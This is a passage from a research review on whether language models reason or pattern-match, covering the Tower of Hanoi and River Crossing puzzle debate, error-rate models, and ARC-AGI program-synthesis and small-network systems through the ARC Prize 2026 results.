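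Lawsen then asked the models to write a short function in the programming language Lua that prints the moves for 15 discs, instead of listing the moves themselves. In a small number of trials, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and two other models nearly always succeeded, using under 5,000 tokens. This shows that the models know the recursive method, but not that they could have worked it out, because many textbooks contain code for this puzzle. The test also didn't require them to carry out the method for hundreds of steps, which they had failed to do earlier.

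Lawsen's other, decisive objection was that some of Apple's River Crossing puzzles had no solution. In the puzzle, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. This is impossible for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, but Apple included those sizes and gave the models zero for failing to solve them.

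Shojaee and colleagues now report River Crossing results only for puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They point out that most of their models already failed with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, while Claude could solve a five-disc Tower of Hanoi in 31. They suspect this is because larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. Lawsen argues instead that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, because each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, whereas other puzzles require a search.

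Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran both puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable crossings. Gemini reliably solved crossings with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

This pattern supports Lawsen. With a boat for four, two pairs can repeatedly cross and one pair can row back. Every actor stays with their agent, so the rule is never broken, and 100 pairs need 197 crossings. Once a model has found this loop, it only has to repeat it. With five pairs and a boat for three, there is no such loop, and the model has to search among positions that mostly don't lead to a solution. Gemini could repeat a simple procedure for nearly 200 moves but had difficulty finding a complicated solution with far fewer moves.

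Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time and gave it the current position before each request. Its success rate still fell sharply at around eight discs, so having to write one long list of moves doesn't fully explain the failures. When two copies of the model took turns instead, they struggled from four discs. They rarely broke the rules but moved discs back and forth without getting closer to the goal, which points to a failure to follow a plan rather than random slips.

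### What the wrong answers look like

Errors can distinguish explanations that predict the same score. A faulty program makes the same kind of mistake wherever its faulty step applies, as when a sorting program always puts capital letters first. A correct program run on an unreliable machine makes scattered mistakes at a measurable rate. A model that completes patterns drifts towards familiar answers, as Zhao and colleagues' models did by replacing the second alphabet shift with a position shift. Small changes to a correct program reproduced about half of the wrong ARC answers, so many of those answers are the kind a faulty program gives.

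Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, make the case for an unreliable machine. They propose that a model's attention is slightly inaccurate, that the inaccuracies add up over a long text of similar tokens, and that a wrong token results when the total passes a threshold. Their formula for accuracy, a, has two adjustable numbers. One, r, is a noise rate, and the other, q, is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. If q is 2, the formula for a task of length c reduces to:

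a = 1 − exp( −1 / (r c²) )

With r at 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. If errors were independent and accuracy at length 100 were also 63%, accuracy would be about 80% at 50 and 40% at 200. The formula therefore predicts that accuracy stays near perfect as length grows and then falls steeply, which looks like a collapse even though the way the model works hasn't changed.

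Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula for the decline in accuracy on eight tasks, including list reversal, arithmetic and the Tower of Hanoi, using about 200,000 prompts with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The formula usually fitted well, though results deviated from it in some cases and it failed completely in one. They offer it as an alternative to Apple's account that reasoning collapses. However, a formula with two adjustable numbers can fit many kinds of decline, and they also found signs that models use inconsistent methods for arithmetic. The formula shows that a steep fall in accuracy is compatible with a sound procedure, but a good fit alone can't establish that a model has one.

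*BeyondBench* (2025) describes one attempt by Qwen3-4B, without extended reasoning, at the Tower of Hanoi with seven discs. The model made 22 correct moves, then tried to put disc 5 on top of a smaller disc. The shortest solution moves the smallest disc, disc 1, on every odd-numbered move, so a model that was following the method but had lost track of the pegs would still have moved disc 1 at move 23. After 40 more invalid moves, Qwen3-4B declared the puzzle finished at move 63 of the 127 required. The shortest solution for six discs takes 63 moves, so the model may have defaulted to the length of a more familiar answer, but one attempt can't confirm this.

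The design of *LEAD* (2026) could settle such cases, because it gives the model the best strategy and requires it to write the resulting position after every move. If the model makes a right move but then writes the wrong position, it has lost track of the discs. If it makes a wrong move from a right position, it has misapplied the strategy.

### Newer models on the same puzzles

Models have since overcome some of these failures. Most of the models Apple tested in early 2025 failed River Crossing with three pairs, but Gemini 2.5 Pro solved it later that year. The performance gap between common and rare tasks had already narrowed with o1. Nobody has published a comparable test of how output probability affects the leading models of 2026, so the size of that effect is unknown.

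The next generation of models still failed on long problems. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2, on nine puzzles. They kept three of Apple's puzzles and added others such as Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy often fell by more than 50 percentage points beyond a certain size, which varied by task. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help, and doing better on one kind of puzzle didn't carry over to others.

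A solver that uses the right method can still fail abruptly as problems get longer. In the Tower of Hanoi, a solver that gets 0.1% of moves wrong would solve 77% of eight-disc puzzles but only 2% of twelve-disc ones. This is a counterexample to the argument of Utsho and colleagues, who take an abrupt fall in accuracy as a sign of pattern matching because they expect a real algorithm to degrade gradually. They define the point of collapse as the size at which accuracy falls fastest, but any declining curve has such a point. For this solver, it lies between nine and ten discs.

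Comparing puzzles whose solutions are the same length avoids this difficulty. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) argues that what a model can learn depends on how quickly a puzzle's solutions lengthen, how many moves are available at each step, and how much of the position the solver must consider to make a move. If slips were the only cause of failure, a model that knew the methods for two such puzzles should fail at about the same rate on both. If it still failed far more often on one, it would have to be weaker at choosing moves there. Giving that puzzle's pieces and rules unfamiliar names would test whether familiarity explained the difference.

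## How systems that write and run code differ from models that reason in text

Lawsen found that models unable to list the moves for a large Tower of Hanoi can often write a short function that prints them. A computer running such a function can't lose track of the discs halfway through.

In several systems for ARC puzzles, a language model writes a program, an interpreter runs it, and other software compares the result with the examples. These systems synthesise programs by any reasonable definition, so we can use them as a standard for judging models that do all the work in text.

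### Proposing, running and repairing

*Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, 2025) describes SOAR, a system that writes and runs code. For each puzzle, a language model writes 3,000 Python functions, and an interpreter runs each one on the example inputs. The model then makes another 3,000 attempts to repair functions that failed.

Suppose one of the failed functions in the bar puzzle keeps the leftmost bar. SOAR would show the model this function, the grids it produced and the grids it should have produced, with each result marked as a success or a failure. The model might then change only the line that picks the column. SOAR mostly chooses functions to repair that fit more of the examples, but it sometimes tries less promising ones, and it can send a repaired function back for another repair.

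At the end, SOAR chooses its answers by a weighted vote across all 6,000 functions. Each function produces a grid for the new input, and a grid's score is the sum of the example accuracies of the functions that produced it. Suppose 40 functions keep the tallest bar and fit both examples, while 100 keep the leftmost bar and fit only one of the two. The column of 8s then scores 40, and the column of 5s, which is wrong, scores 50. SOAR would still solve this puzzle because it submits the top two grids, as ARC's rules allow.

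With one program per puzzle, the open models that Pourcel and colleagues used solved only 1% to 2% of the 400 test puzzles, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 solved 8% and Claude 4 Sonnet solved almost 21%. With the full search, the open models solved 14% to 26%. The search didn't change the models' weights, so the gain came from writing thousands of programs and choosing reliably among them.

### What running a program adds

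The interpreter mainly contributes a check that stays accurate over thousands of candidates. Suppose three of 3,000 candidates are right. A judge that accepts every right candidate and only 1% of wrong ones would accept about 30 wrong ones along with the three right ones, so a random choice from those it accepted would be right about 9% of the time. Running the programs on the examples eliminates every wrong program except those that happen to fit.

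A model that works only in text has to apply a rule to the examples itself, and it often fails to do this properly. LeGris and colleagues reconstructed faulty rules from Qwen3.5-27B's wrong answers. Most of these rules failed at least one of the puzzle's own examples, so running them as code on those examples would have exposed the errors.

But an interpreter can't choose between two rules that both fit, such as the tallest-bar rule and the colour rule in the bar puzzle.

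Two entries in the 2025 competition, by Jeremy Berman and Eric Pang, use an evolutionary search, in which a model repeatedly revises the most promising candidate programs. According to ARC Prize, Berman's programs are instructions in ordinary language, while Pang's are Python functions. Pang's system also builds a library of reusable functions to guide later searches. A function that measures the height of a column, for example, could help with many puzzles besides the one with the bars.

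No interpreter can run Berman's instructions, so a language model has to carry them out. Software can still compare the resulting grid with the right one cell by cell, but the check is only as reliable as the model's work. If the model applies a correct rule accurately to 90% of grids, the rule will pass all three examples of a typical puzzle only 73% of the time, and the model may also make a mistake on the new input. However, "remove the object that doesn't belong" is easy to write in words and hard in Python. ARC Prize gave both papers a runner-up award, which doesn't settle whether words or code work better.

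### Poetiq's loop around a reasoning model

Berman's and Pang's methods came before the strongest reasoning models, which already check their own work in the chain of thought. The company Poetiq tested whether a loop outside the model still helps. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes Poetiq's system, which runs its code, checks the output, fixes errors and combines several independent runs.

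The software raised Gemini 3 Pro's ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54% and reached similar accuracy with Claude Opus 4.5, according to Poetiq. So even a model trained to reason at length could solve many more puzzles with outside feedback.

It isn't clear how much of the gain came from feedback and how much from extra computation. The loop made each puzzle about 38 times as expensive for Gemini. To separate the two, someone would have to spend the same amount on ordinary samples from Gemini and choose the answer by vote. ARC Prize adds that the loops it has seen are built for a particular kind of task.

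People can also build so much of the solution into the surrounding software that the model has little left to work out. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports an extreme case from tests with Duke University. With a hand-made harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The designers probably supplied much of the procedure for the first game.

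### Turning failed programs into lessons

An interpreter can also help a model learn. GRPO gets no signal from a group of answers that are all wrong, but SOAR can use them through hindsight relabelling, which treats a wrong program as the right answer to a different puzzle.

The function that keeps the leftmost bar fails the bar puzzle. But if we run it on the example inputs and use its outputs as the new example outputs, we get a puzzle about leftmost bars that the function is certain to solve. SOAR does this with 6,000 programs for each of 400 training puzzles, producing 2.4 million solved puzzles. It then trains the model on at most 50 of these per original puzzle, half from the most accurate programs and half from the least accurate. It also trains the model on successful repairs.

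After four rounds of searching and training, the models solved another 10% to 19% of the test puzzles. Training on the test puzzles, without their answers, added 3% to 5%. The best result was 52%. Pourcel and colleagues used no human-written solutions, although their models had learned Python from human code in pretraining.

Relabelling works because running a program shows exactly what it does. A chain of thought is harder to reuse. If a model reasons its way to a wrong grid, it may have followed a clear rule for a different puzzle, or it may have switched rules partway through. Someone would have to find out which before using the chain as a correct example of anything.

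### Writing programs and predicting grids

A system that writes programs and a system that predicts grids can score similarly while solving different puzzles. The standard evidence is the 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues, which won that year's top paper prize (Chollet and colleagues).

The program-writing model solved about 75 of 400 puzzles, and the grid-predicting model solved about 61. Using the grid-predicting model whenever the other found no program that fitted the examples raised the total to about 106. So roughly half of the puzzles that the grid-predicting model could solve were ones for which the program-writing model had found no working program. We would expect much more overlap if both models had used the same hidden method and differed only in how they presented the answer.

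Li and colleagues' models were pretrained, so nobody could be sure which kinds of puzzle were new to them. Ouellette (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in the ARC-AGI Domain*, avoided this problem for most of the systems he compared by controlling all their training data. He built 14 training tasks from simple operations such as recolouring, flipping and shifting, and 7 test tasks that combined the same operations in new ways. Some test tasks needed much longer programs than any training task.

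His own system, GridCoder 2, writes programs in a small language made for these puzzles. To turn every coloured cell into colour 2, a program takes four steps:

1. List which cells are empty.
2. Make a list of new colours, with 0 for each empty cell and 2 for every other cell.
3. Delete the first list.
4. Write the new colours into the grid.

GridCoder 2 runs each instruction as soon as the network has written it and gives the result back to the network, which then predicts the next instruction. This is called execution-guided synthesis. The network therefore does not have to infer what its unfinished program has done so far.

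The software also stores the alternatives it has not yet tried, whereas a model reasoning in text may lose track of them. Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.6 to starting with a flip and 0.3 to starting with a shift. The software tries the flip first. If the best next step after the flip has a probability of 0.4, that two-step program has a joint probability of 0.24. This is lower than 0.3, so the software tries the shift next.

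Ouellette compared GridCoder 2 with four other systems:

- the same network without the search
- an older version that doesn't see the results of its instructions
- an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, in which GPT-4.1-mini wrote and revised Python programs
- a language model that predicted grids after test-time fine-tuning, which means further training on the examples of the puzzle it is about to solve

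Each system had three minutes per puzzle. GridCoder 2 was the best at composing new solutions. AlphaEvolve solved only the easiest tasks. On a task that required recolouring the cells and then shifting them right, it found the recolouring immediately but never found the shift, however often it revised the program.

The grid-predicting model did worse than GridCoder 2 although it had trained on four times as many example pairs. Ouellette concludes that test-time fine-tuning mainly helps a model use what it learned in training but otherwise fails to rely on. This resembles the claim that outcome rewards only reweight what a base model can already do. Akyürek and colleagues had earlier taken gains from test-time fine-tuning as evidence that models could handle puzzles with a new structure. Ouellette objects that they used a pretrained model and public puzzles, so the model may have already trained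 on similar puzzles.

GridCoder 2 had a large advantage because Ouellette designed its language for these puzzles and included the operations they required. The fine-tuned model had to learn those operations from grids. The experiment supports the idea that running each step helps a system combine familiar parts, but none of the five systems was a reasoning model, so the results don't show whether a long chain of thought would have done as well.

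### Small networks that never write a program

Some systems do well on ARC puzzles without writing a rule in any form. One is the Tiny Recursive Model, and Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's paper on it won the top paper prize in 2025. The model has seven million weights, about a hundred-thousandth as many as DeepSeek-R1. It holds the question, its current answer and hidden numbers that it uses as working notes. In each round, it updates the notes several times and then revises the answer, for up to 16 rounds. It can therefore correct errors in earlier answers, as a reasoning model can in a chain of thought, but without writing any text.

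CompressARC, which trains a new network on each puzzle alone, is based on the principle that the best explanation of some data is the one that lets us store it in the fewest bits. For the bar puzzle, "keep the tallest bar" is much shorter than a list of every cell in every output grid. An ordinary synthesiser would try many programs to find the shortest. CompressARC instead adjusts its network's weights gradually until they give a compact description of the examples, which takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on a consumer graphics card.

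Vakde takes a middle course in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*. He trains one small transformer on all the puzzles, with the test answers hidden, and gives each puzzle its own learned set of numbers. Those numbers must hold most of what distinguishes one puzzle's rule from another's, while the shared weights hold what the puzzles have in common.

At the other extreme, *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, a system with no neural network. It also looks for the most compact description of the examples, but does so with an evolutionary search through readable programs.

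| System | What it produces | Weights | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOAR | Python functions | Large language models | 52% | not given |
| CompressARC | Grids | 76,000 | 20% | 4% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | Grids | 7 million | 45% | 8% |
| Vakde's transformer | Grids | not given | 44% | 7% |
| Cognizant's transformer | Grids | 75 million | 76% | 17% |
| AlexNot | Readable programs | none | not given | 13% |

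Most of these figures are the developers' own results on public puzzles. The networks that predict grids lose most of their score on ARC-AGI-2, where the rules have more steps. AlexNot beats three of them there, at $0.000035 per puzzle. We would expect this if explicit programs were better for combining steps. But Cognizant's network beats AlexNot, and so did NVARC, a purely neural system that won the 2025 competition with 24% on the private puzzles.

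Case and Danger combined AlexNot with NVARC and scored 31.5% on the competition's leaderboard. If the leaderboard puzzles are about as hard as the private ones, the two systems must solve partly different puzzles, as Li and colleagues' two models did.

Cognizant originally wanted to train a network to score candidate grids, so that an evolutionary search could work towards the right one. The search did worse than the researchers had hoped, and the network they had built only to supply it with candidates became the main result.

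Whether CompressARC and the Tiny Recursive Model synthesise programs depends on what counts as a program. ARC Prize says both train weights to represent a program that solves the task. They have a specification in the examples, a space of possible weights, a search through that space and a measure of fit. The trained network also gives answers for inputs it hasn't seen, but it doesn't provide a rule that a person can read, correct or reuse in another puzzle. These systems therefore show that a system can find a working procedure without stating it, but not that pattern completion is enough for ARC.

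### The tools that Astra wrote

People designed the systems above so that the model would write programs, but GPT-6 Astra sometimes wrote them without being told to. Besides the two harnesses that produced its published ARC-AGI-3 scores, ARC Prize ran the model in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it write and run its own code. There, Astra built a set of tools for each game, including programs to read the board, simulate the game and search for a plan.

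In tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, the system first wrote a program to find a way through the maze. It then wrote a second program with the rules of combat, a third that predicted how the patrols would move, and a fourth that compared the predictions with what happened in the game.

That last program serves as a verifier. If the simulation predicts that a patrol will turn left and it turns right, the mismatch is a counterexample that shows which part of Astra's theory to change. Astra's shorthand notes in the other harnesses could also contain a wrong prediction, but Astra could find the mistake only by reading them.

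A simulator also affects the score. ARC-AGI-3 penalises extra moves in the game, but a program can try thousands of moves in a simulation without making any of them in the game itself. Once Astra had worked out the rules well enough to simulate them, it could therefore find a plan by brute force. ARC Prize says that results from PRO-LONG measure the model and its tools together, and points out that the people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

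Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, so it didn't need these tools to win. They are more useful as evidence of what it had understood. A working simulator of the patrols sets out their rules in code that anyone can run and test, whereas most of the reasoning behind the 99.9% score is hidden.

### The winners of ARC Prize 2026

The ARC Prize Foundation announced the results of its 2026 competition on 4 December. According to Faisal, four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the first to do so in the competition. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25%, and Tufa Labs came second. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, and Chen came second. All the winning systems are open source and run without an internet connection, so none of them could use GPT-6 Astra or Claude.

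Faisal attributes the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation but doesn't explain how the winning systems work. In its press release *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), Chen's team says only that its system used open-source AI to recognise the rules of unfamiliar puzzles from a few examples. That description would fit a system that writes Python, one that predicts grids after further training, or one that does both. The jump from 24% to 91% in a year therefore isn't, by itself, evidence for either approach.

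The first-place paper, by Alexis Fox and colleagues, instead let a model use code to search a record of everything it had seen and done. A model playing an unfamiliar game could, for example, find every time it had pressed a certain key and compare the results. The model still has to think of the rule itself, using the evidence the code retrieves.

Small networks improved too. Faisal reports that a network with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Cognizant's network, about the same size, had scored 17% on that benchmark in September, though possibly on different puzzles.

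### How the model thought of the code

When a model writes a function and an interpreter runs it, we know what computation produced the grid. We can read the function and run it on new inputs to see whether it follows the tallest bar or the most common colour. With a chain of thought, researchers have to edit sentences or activations to find this out. So code largely settles whether the stated rule produced the answer, which is one part of the dispute over reasoning models.

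A model that writes a function to find the tallest bar may have built it from the examples, or it may have adapted one of the many functions in its training data that find the largest column in a table. Running the code doesn't show which of these happened, so all the questions about how a model arrives at a rule in words also apply to a rule in Python.

How much this matters depends on how much the system has to search. SOAR's models rarely solved a puzzle with a single program, so most of their solutions came from proposing many programs and testing them. In those cases the system found a program that the model would seldom have written in one attempt, even if all the parts were familiar. A stronger model may write the right function on its first attempt. The interpreter then only confirms the answer, and we still don't know whether the model remembered the function or worked it out. As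 models improve, we can therefore learn less from the loop of proposing and testing programs.

A system can still synthesise a program from familiar parts. AlexNot certainly searches for programs, since it has no network that could have memorised any, but people supplied the pattern-matchers that guide its search, based on what they considered basic knowledge of objects and shapes. GridCoder 2 can use only the 34 basic elements that Ouellette put into its language for these tasks. If these systems synthesise programs from parts that people gave them, then a language model that builds a new function from parts it learned in pretraining is synthesising a program too.

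Code also makes some questions about how a model reasons easier to test. Researchers can count how many programs a model writes before one fits, and check whether each repair fixes the error that the interpreter found. They could also give the model false feedback, such as a wrong output that its function didn't produce. A model that uses the feedback should change the part of the function that could have caused that output, or run the function again and find that the report was false. If it makes the same revision whatever the feedback, it is probably working towards a program it had already selected.
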